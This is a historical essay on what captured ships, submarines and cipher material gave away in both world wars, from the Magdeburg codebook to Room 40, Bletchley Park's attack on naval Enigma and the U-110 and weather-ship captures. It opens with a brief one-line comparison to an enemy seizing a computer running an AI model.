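# What captured ships, aircraft and code machines gave away, and what a captured AI copy would

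## What a captured ship or machine can give away

When one side seizes an enemy ship, aircraft or cipher machine, it gains the vehicle or machine itself and whatever information the crew failed to destroy. The information is often worth more. The captor may find codebooks, cipher settings, stored messages and evidence of what the enemy's intelligence service has overheard. The side that lost it has to work out what the captor can do with each item and what to change. Navies and air forces have faced that problem for more than a century. It now arises for AI systems too, since an enemy who seizes a computer running one may get the trained model along with the passwords and files it was using.

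### The Magdeburg codebook

The German light cruiser *Magdeburg* was a modest loss as a ship. One of her three turbines had broken down and her crew had been hastily assembled, according to Beesly's *Room 40* (1982), a history of British naval codebreaking in the First World War. On 26 August 1914, she ran aground in thick fog off Odensholm, a Russian island at the entrance to the Gulf of Finland. Her captain, Richard Habenicht, spent the night trying to free her.

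An account on HistoryNet, a military history site, describes what happened to the secret papers over the next few hours. The crew burned one copy of the navy's main codebook in the stokehold, kept two more to signal to their rescuers, and forgot another in a locker in Habenicht's cabin. Then somebody lit the fuses of the demolition charges by mistake, which left four and a half minutes to abandon ship. One radioman threw his codebook over the side. Another jumped with the cipher papers in his hands and lost them in the water. A Russian boarding officer later broke open the captain's locker and found the forgotten book.

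Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy at the time, told a more romantic version, in which the Russians took the book from the arms of a drowned sailor. Beesly doubts this because the copy that went to London, number 151, has no saltwater marks. He also cites a Russian officer who had heard that the book was in the charthouse, so its exact hiding place remains uncertain. He is sure that the Russians got the codebook, the current cipher key, a gridded chart of the Baltic, the bridge log and the war diary. They also took Habenicht and 57 of his men prisoner.

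Russia offered a copy of the book to its British ally, which received it at the Admiralty on 13 October. A small group of codebreakers there, soon known as Room 40, had been studying German radio messages for two months. They had sorted the messages by appearance and addressee but had read none. By early November they were reading many.

On 14 December Room 40's codebreakers deciphered a message from the German admiral Franz von Hipper that revealed when his ships would sail. British squadrons waited on his route home, but he shelled Scarborough and Hartlepool and then slipped past them in fog and rain. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40*, a scholarly encyclopedia entry, counts the raid as a failure of detection. HistoryNet's fuller narrative treats it as a partial success, because the Admiralty knew that Hipper was coming but did not know his target and wrongly believed that the main German fleet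 was staying in port. The next warning came on 23 January 1915, when Room 40 read an order for a reconnaissance of the Dogger Bank, a shoal in the North Sea. The following morning British battlecruisers met the Germans there, sank the armoured cruiser *Blücher* and badly damaged two larger ships.

### Codes, ciphers and keys

A code replaces whole words and phrases. Sender and receiver hold identical books that list a meaningless group of letters or figures for each expression they are likely to need. In the book from the *Magdeburg*, the *Signalbuch der Kaiserlichen Marine* or SKM, the group for *Oktober* was OAX. A cipher replaces or reorders single letters or figures according to a rule. The German navy enciphered its coded messages. A clerk looked up *Oktober*, found OAX, replaced each letter using a table, and transmitted, say, JVM. The British did not know about the second step at first,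 so when they looked up the transmitted groups, they found gibberish or nothing.

In this arrangement the book was part of the fixed design, and the substitution table was the key, which the correspondents could change without changing anything else. In a cipher machine, the wiring is part of the design, and the key is the way the operator sets the machine up that day.

Once the Germans had lost the design, the key protected very little. It is unclear whether the *Magdeburg*'s own key reached London while it was still in force, but the British had to work out the table for themselves anyway. A naval paymaster named Rotter did this using a series of messages that the Germans had numbered consecutively. He could guess which numbers should appear and look up their groups in the book. The table always replaced a given letter with the same substitute, so a correct guess that JVM stood for OAX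 would reveal three letters of the table, and those letters recurred in many other groups. The book also let him check each step, because a wrong guess produced groups that were not in it or made no sense.

A Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris had warned against relying on such books three decades earlier. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of 1883 for a French military journal, set out six requirements for an army's cipher system. Three concern convenience: the system should suit the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to work, and be simple to use. The other three concern security:

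- The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
- It must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm.
- Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and to change it at will.

The second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the principle as "the enemy knows the system."

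Kerckhoffs was thinking of capture when he wrote that a system should not need secrecy. He meant secrecy about its material part: tables, code dictionaries and mechanical apparatus. He argued that if many people hold such things, any engagement that one of them fights in can compromise the whole system. (A secret is compromised when its owner must presume the enemy knows it, whether or not the enemy has used it.) For this reason alone, he wanted the French army to give up its code dictionary. The SKM had the same weakness, since ships throughout the German fleet carried the same book and the loss of one copy exposed them all.

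The principle is a standard for designers and does not guarantee that a captured system will stay secure. It also depends on the next requirement, which covers changing the key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, complain that people quote the rule about enemy hands and forget the clause about changing the key. Petitcolas reads the two requirements together as general advice that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure.

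### Six kinds of yield

A captor may find more than cipher keys. If he gets the equipment, he can study its design, look for faults that the makers missed, and build copies. The owner may have relied on the design staying secret, though by Kerckhoffs's standard a cipher system should be secure even when the enemy knows its design. Changing the design then means replacing every machine in use.

Current and future keys are of more immediate use. With the current key, the captor can read messages as the intended receiver does. He may also get keys for the days ahead, because a ship going to sea for weeks has to carry the settings for those weeks. Kerckhoffs recalls a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Marshal Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders in Spain, and used it to help his countrymen retake Lerida and Mequinenza.

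Although an expired key is useless for reading new messages, a captor can still use it to read old ones he has recorded. He may have months of the owner's radio traffic on file that he could never read. If he obtains the March key in June, he can read the messages from March. The owner cannot prevent this, because he cannot take back what he has already transmitted.

Stored documents and messages may need no deciphering. HistoryNet lists charts of German minefields among the *Magdeburg*'s papers, which would have been useful to Russian captains even if nobody had broken a German message. Enciphered papers are only as safe as their cipher. Kerckhoffs describes two volumes of letters containing the secrets of the royalist party, which the French general Moreau found in the Austrian general Klinglin's wagons. Klinglin's cipher replaced each letter of the alphabet with a fixed two-figure number,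 so a competent codebreaker would have broken it quickly.

The capture of a ship or aircraft that was collecting signals intelligence (SIGINT) causes a different kind of loss. SIGINT is what one side learns by intercepting the other's communications and radar. The crew needs to know which transmitters to listen for, and it will have recordings and notes of what it has heard. From these the captor can learn the owner's sources and methods, meaning which signals the owner can collect and how.

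Captured operators know routines that nobody wrote down, and they can explain the papers that survive. In interrogation notes from late 1944, which the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA, has released, German prisoners from several regiments agreed that since about 10 November their call signs had changed every day at three in the morning and their radio frequencies every third day at the same hour. Another report, the NSA's *First Detailed Interrogation of Richter*, covers a cipher clerk of the German air force who had deserted in Greece that October. He gave his questioners a specimen cipher key and told them about the orders for destroying signals material likely to fall into enemy hands. Prisoners also lie, guess and misremember. The interrogators in the first set of notes rated one man's reliability as poor, and the timetable is credible because several prisoners agreed on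 it.

### Two directions of gain

A captor can benefit from all this in two ways. He may become able to read the owner's messages, as the British did with the SKM, or he may find out which of his own messages the owner has been reading. The capture of U-110, a German submarine that the British boarded in 1941, mainly helped the British read German messages. The captures of the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968 and the American EP-3E surveillance aircraft in 2001 largely gave the captors a chance to learn about American eavesdropping on them.

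If the owner suspects that a captor is reading his messages, he can shut the captor out of new traffic by supersession, which means replacing keys or codes that may be in enemy hands. So the captor has reason to hide both the capture and what he learns from it. After the Scarborough raid, Churchill had to bear public anger in silence because he could not reveal how close the British squadrons had come to Hipper without endangering the source of British intelligence. During the submarine campaign, according to 1914-1918-online, the few officials who knew about Room 40 feared that if the navy tried to protect every threatened ship, the Germans would guess the reason and change their communications.

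A capture that reveals the owner's eavesdropping does a different kind of damage, which he can't undo by changing his own keys. If the Germans had captured a file of Room 40's decrypts in 1915, it might not have helped them read any British signals. But they would have learned from it that the British had their codebook, and they could have replaced it. The captor gains by changing his own codes and habits, which he can do openly. The owner can only look for another way to listen, and until he finds one he hears less than before.

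One capture can bring both gains, but they call for different responses from the owner. Changing all the keys solves only part of the problem.

### Three questions about every loss

After a capture, the owner normally carries out a damage assessment to determine what was lost, what the captor can do with it, and what must change. The findings depend largely on how long each item stays useful, whether the owner can replace it, and whether he knows it is gone.

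Captured information stays useful for very different lengths of time, even within one bag of papers. Kerckhoffs rejected the view, held by some officers of his day, that a field cipher need only resist for three or four hours because orders didn't have to stay secret any longer. He pointed out that the commander of a besieged town who reports his situation to a relieving army needs secrecy for much longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. In November 1944, a captured list of German call signs was out of date by the next morning, but the knowledge that the call signs changed daily at three o'clock stayed useful until the timetable changed.

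Replacing a captured key or codebook is hard. Kerckhoffs thought a changeable key essential, but he also called the freedom to change it a deceptive advantage that an army could not count on through a long campaign. The German navy's experience supported both points. After losing the *Magdeburg*, it did not change its cipher key until 20 October 1914, and it then kept the new key for three months. It sent orders for new keys by radio, and in the confusion of a changeover ships sometimes repeated a message in the old key after sending it in the new one, which gave Room 40 the same text in both. The codebook was harder to replace because it had some 34,300 entries and a great many holders, and it stayed in general use until the summer of 1916. Some ships then refused its successor as too complicated, and the changeover lasted until May 1917.

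How quickly an owner acts should depend on whether he knows of the loss. Germany lost three codebooks in 1914 and knew a different amount about each loss. It had good reason to suspect that the Russians had the SKM. Prince Heinrich, who commanded in the Baltic, wrote that they certainly had secret charts from the *Magdeburg* and probably had the codebook and key too. Germany knew it had lost the second book, which was used with merchant ships. An Australian boarding party had taken it from the steamer *Hobart* in August, and by November Germany was warning by radio that the code was compromised. Germany had no idea that the British had the third book. The commander of a sinking torpedo boat had thrown it overboard in a lead-lined chest, which a British trawler brought up six weeks later.

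The navy's own warnings had less effect than they should have, and it went on using the *Hobart* code until 1916, well over a year later. According to *Why Germany Lost*, a 1927 newspaper report in Papers Past, Habenicht was on trial at Göttingen for letting the Allies get the signal book. A German naval officer who reviewed the affair in 1934 called the loss of the book disastrous and blamed much of the damage on the navy's failure to bring in new codes afterwards.

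## Naval Enigma and the first captures, 1939 to April 1941

The German navy adopted the Enigma cipher machine in 1926, and by 1939 all the German armed services relied on it. In theory it nearly met Kerckhoffs's requirements, because an enemy who captured a machine still needed the current settings, which the navy kept changing.

Britain's codebreakers worked for the Government Code and Cypher School, which had grown out of Room 40 and moved in 1939 to Bletchley Park, north of London. A section there called Hut 8, led by the mathematician Alan Turing, attacked naval Enigma. Its main target was the key for home waters, which the British called Dolphin and which U-boats in the Atlantic also used.

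### How the navy keyed a message

An Enigma looks like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. When the operator presses a letter, current runs through a plugboard and three rotors to a reflector, which sends it back by another path to light a lamp marked with the cipher letter. Each rotor is a wheel with its own fixed internal wiring. The right-hand rotor moves one place at every keystroke, and a notch on it makes the middle rotor move from time to time, so the same key can light a different lamp each time.

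Because of the reflector, no letter can ever stand for itself. The substitutions also work in both directions: if O becomes Q, then Q becomes O at the same settings. A receiver could therefore decipher a message by typing it into a machine set up like the sender's. Both operators took the setup from a printed list that covered a month and gave four things for each day:

- **The rotor order.** The operator took three rotors from a set of eight and put them in in a particular sequence. There were 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possibilities.
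- **The ring settings.** Each rotor had a movable ring carrying the alphabet and the notch, and the list fixed its position.
- **The plugboard connections.** Ten cables swapped ten pairs of letters and left six letters alone. Figures in *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a US Navy report, imply about 150 trillion ways of doing this.
- **The basic position,** or *Grundstellung*. The operator turned the rotors to this position only to prepare the start of a message.

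The rotor order and rings usually stayed the same for two days.

Each message also needed its own starting position for the rotors, called the message setting. If a whole day's messages had started from one position, an enemy could have lined them up and solved all the first letters as one simple substitution cipher, all the second letters as another, and so on. The sender then had to tell the receiver which setting he had used. As Copeland explains in *Enigma*, the German air force did this badly. Until May 1940 its operators chose three letters themselves and enciphered them twice in a row, and Polish codebreakers exploited the repetition. After the air force dropped the repetition, the British took advantage of lazy operators who enciphered the setting with the rotors wherever the last message had left them.

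The navy had closed off both approaches in May 1937 by taking the choice of letters out of its operators' heads. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, gives an example:

1. The operator picks three letters from a printed indicator book, say YLA. He types them with the rotors at the day's basic position, and the three letters that light up are his message setting.
2. He picks another group, say YVT, from columns of the book reserved for the key he is using, so that the receiver will know which key it is.
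3. He writes QYVT above YLAG. The Q and the G are padding.
4. He reads off the vertical pairs QY, YL, VA and TG and replaces each one from a bigram table, which lists a substitute for every possible pair of letters. The result, UB LK RS PW, goes out at the beginning and end of the message.

A set had nine bigram tables, with a calendar showing which one to use each day. The receiver looked up the pairs in his own copy, recovered YLA, and typed it at the basic position to get the message setting. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, calls the system "operator proof" because it did not depend on an operator thinking up letters. Crews had strict orders to destroy the tables before abandoning ship.

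Before the end of 1939, Turing worked out how the system operated, using about a hundred messages from May 1937 whose settings the Poles had already found. He knew what the German operators were doing with their letter pairs, but he could not undo it because he did not have the tables.

### Cribs and the bombe

The codebreakers could also attack the text of a message if they had a crib, a guess at some of the plain text. German weather stations, for instance, regularly opened their reports with the same words. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so a codebreaker could slide the guessed phrase along the cipher text and rule out every position where a letter lined up with itself.

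A correctly placed crib could reveal the key, but the plugboard had 150 trillion possible settings, too many to try. Turing found a way to test the rotors first. In one of his examples, the cipher text began DAEDA and the plain text began KEINE, "no", so A stands opposite E at both the second and fifth letters. Suppose the plugboard swaps E with an unknown letter, X. If X enters the rotors at the second letter of the message, A's plugboard partner must come out. If that partner enters the rotors at the fifth letter, X must come out again. This is true for any plugboard setting, so a rotor position is wrong if no letter meets both conditions.

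The bombe was an electromechanical machine that ran this test quickly. Staff wired its many copies of the Enigma's rotors into chains to match the loops in a crib. The machine stepped through all the rotor positions and stopped wherever the loops closed. Many stops happened by chance, so somebody had to try each one by hand. The first bombe reached Bletchley in March 1940. A better model followed in August. It had an addition by another mathematician, Gordon Welchman, that let it work from cribs with fewer loops or none.

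The bombe was too slow for naval messages. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) reports that a bombe could make about 50 runs a day, so testing all 336 naval rotor orders on one machine would have taken almost seven days. The air force used only five rotors, which gave 60 orders (5 × 4 × 3), and testing those would have taken a little over a day. Hut 8 also had to share the machines with other sections. As late as June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes, and only one was generally available for naval work.

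It had hardly any cribs either, because guessing what German naval signals would say required having read many of them, and people had read almost none. Frank Birch, the Room 40 veteran who ran Bletchley's naval section, believed in August 1940 that his staff were producing cribs "of 90% certainty" and that Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn were too impractical to use them. Erskine sides with the mathematicians. Birch wanted them to test cribs with 100,000 possible answers, which would have taken at least eight months even with enough bombes and staff.

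### Banburismus

Turing also thought of a way to identify some of the rotors before using a bombe. Hut 8 called it Banburismus because a printer in Banbury made the worksheets.

It depended on every sender on a given day typing his three letters at the same basic position. If one sender picked YLA and another picked YLO, the first two letters of their message settings would be the same, so their left and middle rotors would start in the same places. Only their right-hand rotors would differ, by at most 25 steps.

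If a codebreaker slid one message along the other by the right number of places, each pair of aligned letters would have been enciphered by machines in the same state. Wherever the two plain texts had the same letter, the two cipher texts would too. Unrelated strings of letters agree at about one place in 26, but two German texts agree more often because German uses some letters far more than others. So the staff punched the messages as holes in long sheets, slid one sheet over another and looked for the offset with more matches than chance would produce. Turing devised a scoring system based on Bayes' theorem to add up the evidence.

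A convincing offset showed how far apart the two right-hand rotors had started. By linking many such distances, the codebreakers could work out where in the alphabet the middle rotor had moved and where it had not. This pointed to particular rotors because, as Sale explains, the Germans had made the mistake of cutting the notches at different letters on different rotors. If the middle rotor had not moved as the right-hand one passed a certain letter, no rotor with its notch at that letter could be in the right-hand slot. With luck, the method also identified the middle rotor. It worked less well on rotors VI, VII and VIII, which only the navy used, because their notches were all in the same places.

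Banburismus left between 3 and 60 rotor orders to test. At 50 runs a day, testing them on one bombe took between an hour and a half and 29 hours. Solving one day's settings usually made the next day's easy to find, because the rotor order was often unchanged and the codebreakers needed only a crib.

The method needed the current bigram tables, because without them nobody could turn UB LK RS PW back into YLA or find out which messages to compare. It also needed heavy traffic, ideally 400 messages a day. It was still possible with 300, but parts of it became much harder. A rough calculation shows why. The first two letters of a three-letter group can be chosen in 676 ways. If senders' choices were spread evenly over these, 400 messages would give about 118 pairs with the same first two letters, but 300 would give only about 66.

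The Germans also sent dummy messages, which began with 30 to 60 letters of more or less nonsensical text and ended in strings of consonants. When two dummy messages were compared, their letters matched at a different rate from those in real German, which could spoil the scoring. Hut 8 wanted to read a whole month of traffic to learn how to allow for the dummies.

### U-33 and Schiff 26

In August 1939 the Poles gave the British a copy of the Enigma and the wiring of rotors I to V, which the mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out. The Poles did not have the three naval rotors, and only 60 of the 336 possible rotor orders use none of those three.

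The German submarine U-33 sank near Ailsa Craig, off the west coast of Scotland, on 12 February 1940, and the British recovered rotors VI and VII from her survivors. They captured rotor VIII in August, but Erskine could find no record in any public archive of where or how.

The navy could not change a rotor's wiring by issuing a new monthly list, so once an enemy had a rotor, its wiring was "permanently possessed", as *German Naval Ciphers* puts it. These three rotors were still in use years later, when Hut 8 was reading U-boat messages. The rotors made it possible to test every rotor order, but they were not enough on their own to read any messages.

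On 26 April 1940 the destroyer HMS *Griffin* captured Schiff 26, an armed German trawler disguised as a Dutch vessel and carrying munitions to Narvik in Norway. The trawler's papers confirmed Turing's account of the indicator system. They included a log with the plain text of signals for 25 and 26 April, which supplied perfect cribs. The British at first overlooked a loose scrap of paper with the plugboard connections and basic positions for 23 and 24 April scribbled on it.

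Hut 8 used this to read six days of traffic, 22 to 27 April. It solved 23 April on 11 May. Joan Clarke, a young mathematician who arrived on 17 June with only a very sketchy introduction to Enigma, solved three of the other days. She used the first bombe, set up so that the identity of the right-hand rotor didn't matter. Hut 8 had seven rotors, so this left 7 × 6 = 42 rotor orders to test instead of 210. The messages were about two months old when she solved them.

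Schiff 26 may have had more on board, but British sailors seem to have looted her before naval intelligence could examine her properly. Most of the men at the fleet's base at Scapa Flow soon knew about the capture. An inquiry cast doubt on the intelligence officer's report of the looting and called him "overwrought", which Erskine thinks unfair. Birch wrote after the war that, without the looting, Hut 8 might have read naval Enigma continuously from May 1940, a year earlier than it did. Erskine considers this speculative but reasonable.

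A full year seems too much to attribute to one trawler. The German navy brought in a new set of bigram tables, called Bach, on 1 July 1940, so any tables aboard in April would have been useful for about two months. Hut 8 might have learned enough in those months to reconstruct the new set, but it would have had only one early bombe to work with. Birch himself recorded in October 1940 that Turing and Twinn had told him a new capture would let them keep reading from day to day. They based this partly on two advantages Hut 8 had lacked in the spring, much more traffic and much better machinery.

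Ian Fleming, a naval intelligence officer who later created James Bond, had proposed crash-landing a captured German bomber with an armed crew, who would overpower the men of the German rescue boat and seize its papers. When the navy cancelled the operation, Turing and Twinn came to complain. Birch wrote that they arrived "like undertakers cheated of a nice corpse". Erskine is glad that nobody tried it, because he thinks it had almost no chance of success and might have led the Germans to tighten Enigma's security.

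Meanwhile, the codebreakers got their first result from Banburismus. In November 1940, after months of work, Hugh Foss solved the traffic for 8 May, a day others had given up on. His first set of instructions for the bombe had produced 256 stops, all wrong, before the staff modified the machine. The solution was evidence that the method could work, but the messages were six months old and predated the change of tables, so they did not help with current traffic.

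### From the *Krebs* keys to the bigram tables

On 4 March 1941 British commandos raided the Lofoten Islands in Norway, in an operation planned partly to make a capture. The destroyer HMS *Somali* fired on the German armed trawler *Krebs*, and a boarding party took the trawler's Dolphin keys for all of February.

The keys had run out four days earlier, but Hut 8 had February's intercepted messages on file and could now set up a machine with the right rotors, rings and plugboard for any day of that month. It still could not find the starting position of an individual message, because the bigram tables hid it.

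The codebreakers worked around this with *eins* ("one"), the most common four-letter word in German naval Enigma traffic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of genuine messages. Using a given day's rotor order and plugboard, they enciphered EINS at all 16,900 rotor positions to make a catalogue of every way the word could have been enciphered that day. The machine's stepping mechanism skipped the rest of the 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 combinations.

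They then searched the day's messages for any group of four letters in the catalogue. Erskine gives the example of XIDP, which is what EINS became with the rotors at UCL. If XIDP turned up in a message, somebody set an Enigma to UCL and typed in the cipher text from that point. The position was right if the machine produced EINS VIER, "one four", but the match was an accident if it produced something like EINS XGWU. Accidental matches were common because the catalogue covered about one in 27 of all possible four-letter groups, but about one match in four was genuine.

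A genuine match gave the codebreakers the rotor position at one point in the message, and they could count back from there to the starting position, which was the message setting. They typed the setting at the day's basic position, and because Enigma worked in both directions, the machine returned the three letters that the German operator had taken from his indicator book. By comparing those letters with the groups he had transmitted, they could work out up to three entries in that day's bigram table. The tables also worked in both directions, so if YL became LK, LK became YL.

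The codebreakers needed more than one day's keys. Nine tables of 676 entries make about 3,000 reciprocal pairs. At three pairs a message, finding them all would have taken at least a thousand messages, and more in practice because pairs would have repeated. The calendar also assigned different tables to different days. A month's keys gave the codebreakers enough material, and they went on to read messages from March as well.

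The tables they rebuilt were the Bach set, which was still in force. A key list that was already out of date when the British seized it had therefore given them part of the system the German navy was using that week. Changing the keys every month did not protect the tables, because the navy had kept the same tables since the previous July and had used them to disguise the settings of every message sent in that time.

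### The position at the start of May 1941

Hut 8 now had the wiring of all eight rotors and the current bigram tables, so it could use Banburismus on new traffic. It had also read enough messages to begin learning how German naval signallers wrote and what their dummy messages looked like.

Hut 8 had no current keys and had to solve each one from scratch with very little bombe time. To judge by Erskine's list of captures, it also lacked the indicator book, which the British first obtained from U-110 in May 1941, and the codebooks that U-boats used to shorten their reports. The lack of the weather codebook was particularly frustrating. U-boats used it to encode their weather observations before enciphering them on Enigma, and a German shore station then rebroadcast the data in a weaker cipher, which Bletchley's weather section had been solving since February. With the codebook, Hut 8 could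 have turned those broadcasts back into the exact text that a U-boat had enciphered on its Enigma, which would have given it a regular supply of cribs.

By 10 May it had solved only nine of April's thirty daily keys. Few if any of the messages it had read that year had reached the Admiralty in time to be useful.

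## What was taken from U-110 in May 1941

At the start of May 1941 Hut 8 had the bigram tables but no current keys. Two captures within a few days of each other supplied the missing keys. Papers from a German weather ship, the *München*, reached Bletchley on 10 May and contained the keys Hut 8 needed most. Papers from the submarine U-110 arrived three days later. U-110 became the more famous capture, largely because of the Enigma machine on board.

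### The boarding

On 9 May convoy OB 318 was a week out of Liverpool, bound for North America. Shortly after noon, east of the southern tip of Greenland, U-110 torpedoed two of its ships. The corvette HMS *Aubretia* attacked with depth charges, and at 12.35 the submarine surfaced about 800 yards from the destroyer HMS *Bulldog*, whose captain, Joe Baker-Cresswell, commanded the escort. According to 3rd Escort Group's *Capture of U-110* (1941), which Baker-Cresswell wrote the next day, *Bulldog* opened fire, then used her lighter guns to keep the Germans "rattled". Another destroyer, *Broadway*, tried to ram the submarine, grazed it and dropped a depth charge close to its bow. U-110's crew jumped into the sea.

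Sub-Lieutenant David Balme, aged twenty, took eight men across in a rowing boat with orders to seize all books and anything that looked important. Balme (1941) reported in *Boarding Primrose* that he climbed down through two closed hatches and found the control room deserted, with the lights on and books and gear scattered around. His men formed a chain to pass things up. Because the submarine might sink at any moment, he told them to send up every book that was not obviously light reading, so they included some navigational books of little use. In the wireless office, the telegraphist found signal logs, correspondence and a machine like a typewriter, plugged in as if somebody had just been using it. He pressed some keys, found the results peculiar and sent the machine up the hatch.

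Nobody had tried to destroy anything in that office. Balme thought the Germans had expected the submarine to sink at once, and the prisoners' statements supported this. But he could not explain why the crew had shut both hatches behind them.

He spent about five hours on board. *Bulldog* then towed the submarine toward Iceland, 400 miles away, but U-110 sank at eleven the next morning. Baker-Cresswell called this a bitter blow, although it made the capture easier to hide. He had understood from the start what he might be getting. In a letter quoted in *Operation Primrose* (Balme, 1993), Baker-Cresswell recalled saying "By God! We'll do a Magdeburg!" on his bridge.

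### Old keys and future keys

In June 1944 Birch listed the important Enigma documents that the British had captured. Erskine later published the list with notes. It has eleven numbered entries for U-110, including two sets of keys, one for a month that was over and one for a month that had not begun.

The April keys had expired nine days before the boarding. Hut 8 could use them to read the messages in its files from the 21 days of April it had not yet solved. Most of these messages were too old to help a convoy, but the codebreakers now had another complete month of German naval language, more recent than February's, from which to make cribs.

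The April keys came with a separate list for officers' messages, which Hut 8 had never been able to read. An officer enciphered such a message using the day's ordinary rotor order and ring settings but a plugboard arrangement from the officers' list. A signaller then enciphered the result with the general key. Anyone who held only the general key could remove only the outer layer of encipherment. On 14 May, the day after the papers arrived, Bletchley sent the Admiralty what was probably its first translation of an officers' message, a signal of 21 April.

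U-110 also carried the instructions for a third class of message, for staff, which signallers enciphered twice using settings reserved for that class. The submarine carried no staff keys, and the instructions were of little use without them. Hut 8 solved only one staff key in the whole war.

The June keys could not decrypt anything on the day they reached Bletchley, because nobody had yet enciphered a message with them. They became useful because the German navy did not replace them during the next two and a half weeks. The first June message that Erskine traces bears a German time of 00.17 on 1 June, and Bletchley sent the translation to the Admiralty by teleprinter at 02.37. The two times may come from different clocks, so the exact delay is uncertain, but it was a few hours at most. Hut 8 had been weeks behind in April, but Copeland reports that during June and July it was producing decrypts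 within an hour of receiving the messages.

Birch's list has no keys for May. The current month's keys were also missing from the other ships taken that spring: the *Krebs*, captured in March, yielded February's keys, and the *München*, captured in May, yielded June's. Perhaps each crew had the current sheet to hand and got rid of it, while the old and future sheets stayed in a drawer. This guess fits U-110 less well than the others because Balme saw no sign of destruction. Hut 8 seems to have had to keep solving May's keys itself.

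### The books

The captured books stayed in use longer than any monthly key list. The most important to Hut 8 was the indicator book, from which operators took the three-letter groups they used to begin keying every Dolphin message. It came with a list that allocated columns of the book to particular ciphers. In late 1940, for instance, Dolphin's columns included 361 to 390. A codebreaker who had undone the bigram substitution could therefore look up the group that named the cipher and check that it came from one of Dolphin's columns.

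In his note on Dolphin and Shark, Erskine writes that the indicator book greatly helped with Banburismus, the method of identifying rotors by comparing messages. The German navy introduced a new edition late in 1941, so the captured copy was useful for about half a year.

U-boats used another of the books, the short signal book, to shorten a report to a few code groups, which they enciphered on Enigma before sending. The shorter transmission gave British direction-finding stations less time to locate the transmitter. The copy from U-110 came with two tables used only for these short signals, one of special basic positions and one of message settings. A codebreaker with the ordinary daily key would still have lacked the starting position for the rotors, and even with that he could not have interpreted the code groups without the book. Birch remarks on this entry, "With this we began to read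 the U-Boat short signals."

The submarine also held a complete set of the Bach bigram tables, general instructions for using the machine, the navy's orders for emergency changes of key and a list of keys for a minor signalling system. According to Erskine, the indicator book served a reserve hand cipher as well as Enigma. *The real Enigma machine capture from U110* (2024), a family's account collected by the University of Oxford project Their Finest Hour, attributes the breaking of the hand cipher to documents from the submarine.

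Birch's list covers only documents connected with Enigma, so it omits the charts. Balme's later article mentions gridded charts, which the German navy used to position U-boats, and charts of German minefields and the channels swept through them. He says both kinds were new to the British. He writes that British planners used the minefield charts for several raids, especially the one on St Nazaire in March 1942. If he is right, some papers that needed no deciphering were still useful ten months after the capture.

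### The new tables of 15 June

On 15 June the navy replaced all nine Bach tables with a new set called Fluss. This made the tables from U-110 obsolete about a month after they reached Bletchley, along with those that Hut 8 had worked out from the *Krebs* keys. Hut 8 could not use Banburismus without current tables.

The tables changed on 15 June, in the middle of a month whose keys the British already held. A codebreaker could still set up the right rotors, rings and plugboard from the captured list. He lacked only the starting position of each message, which the new tables hid, and he could find it by searching for *eins*, as Hut 8 had done with February's traffic. Every message he solved this way yielded entries in the new tables.

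So Hut 8 could rebuild the Fluss tables from messages it was reading anyway. The captured list covered the remaining 16 days of June, and keys from another captured weather ship, the *Lauenburg*, covered the 31 days of July. Erskine calls the task simple under these conditions. Drawing on an internal history by Hugh Alexander, who later ran Hut 8, he estimates that the captured keys let Hut 8 start breaking Dolphin with little delay about two months earlier than it otherwise would have.

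The next change of tables is a fair test of that estimate, because Hut 8 had no captured keys when it happened. At the end of November 1941, the German navy introduced a set of tables called Strom and a new indicator book. Bletchley had 16 bombes, four of them out of order, and in early December it had to put every working one on the key for a single day, 30 November. The bombes helped the codebreakers begin to recover the tables quite quickly, but they could not resume Banburismus until the new year, and then only because of another capture. The British had taken the Strom tables and the new indicator book from a patrol boat, the *Geier*, on 26 December, and these reached Hut 8 on 1 January.

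In June Hut 8 usually had only one bombe to use, so a delay of about two months without the captured keys seems quite believable.

From the beginning of August, Hut 8 broke Dolphin without captured keys. The codebreakers had learned from the June and July messages what German signallers were likely to write, which gave them cribs. When the rotor order stayed the same for a second day, a bombe could use a crib to find that day's settings in under 20 minutes.

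### What the weather ships supplied

Baker-Cresswell captured U-110 through luck and quick thinking. Balme writes that the Admiralty had never ordered its escorts to capture a U-boat and that nobody in *Bulldog* had practised boarding one. The captures of the two weather ships were planned. Harry Hinsley, who worked in Birch's naval section, proposed seizing the *München*, which was sending weather reports from north-east of Iceland, and later the *Lauenburg*. Weather ships were useful targets because they stayed at sea long enough to need the next month's keys.

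HMS *Somali*, the destroyer that had caught the *Krebs*, also captured the *München*. Copeland dates the boarding to 7 May. Birch's list gives 9 May, the same day as U-110, but the papers were at Bletchley by the 10th, and the earlier date allows a more plausible time for the journey. The papers included the general Dolphin keys for June and the weather codebook, which gave Hut 8 the regular source of cribs it had lacked.

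The British captured the *Lauenburg* on 28 June near Jan Mayen, an island far north of Iceland. The ship's July keys reached Bletchley on 2 July, a day after they came into force.

Set side by side, the sources of each item look like this:

| Item | From U-110 | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| General keys, April | Yes | Hut 8 had solved nine days |
| General keys, June | Yes | *München*, three days earlier |
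| General keys, July | No | *Lauenburg* |
| Officers' keys, April and June | Yes | None in Birch's list |
| Bach bigram tables | Yes | Hut 8 had rebuilt them |
| Indicator book | Yes | None in Birch's list until December 1941 |
| U-boat short signal book | Yes | None in Birch's list |
| Weather codebook | No | *München* |
| Enigma machine and rotors | Yes | Poland in 1939, later captures |

If *Bulldog* had sunk U-110 with everything aboard, Hut 8 would still have read the general Dolphin traffic from the first hours of June and had the keys it needed to rebuild the tables after the 15th. In his note on Dolphin and Shark, Erskine credits the two weather ships for Hut 8 reading the June and July traffic without delay.

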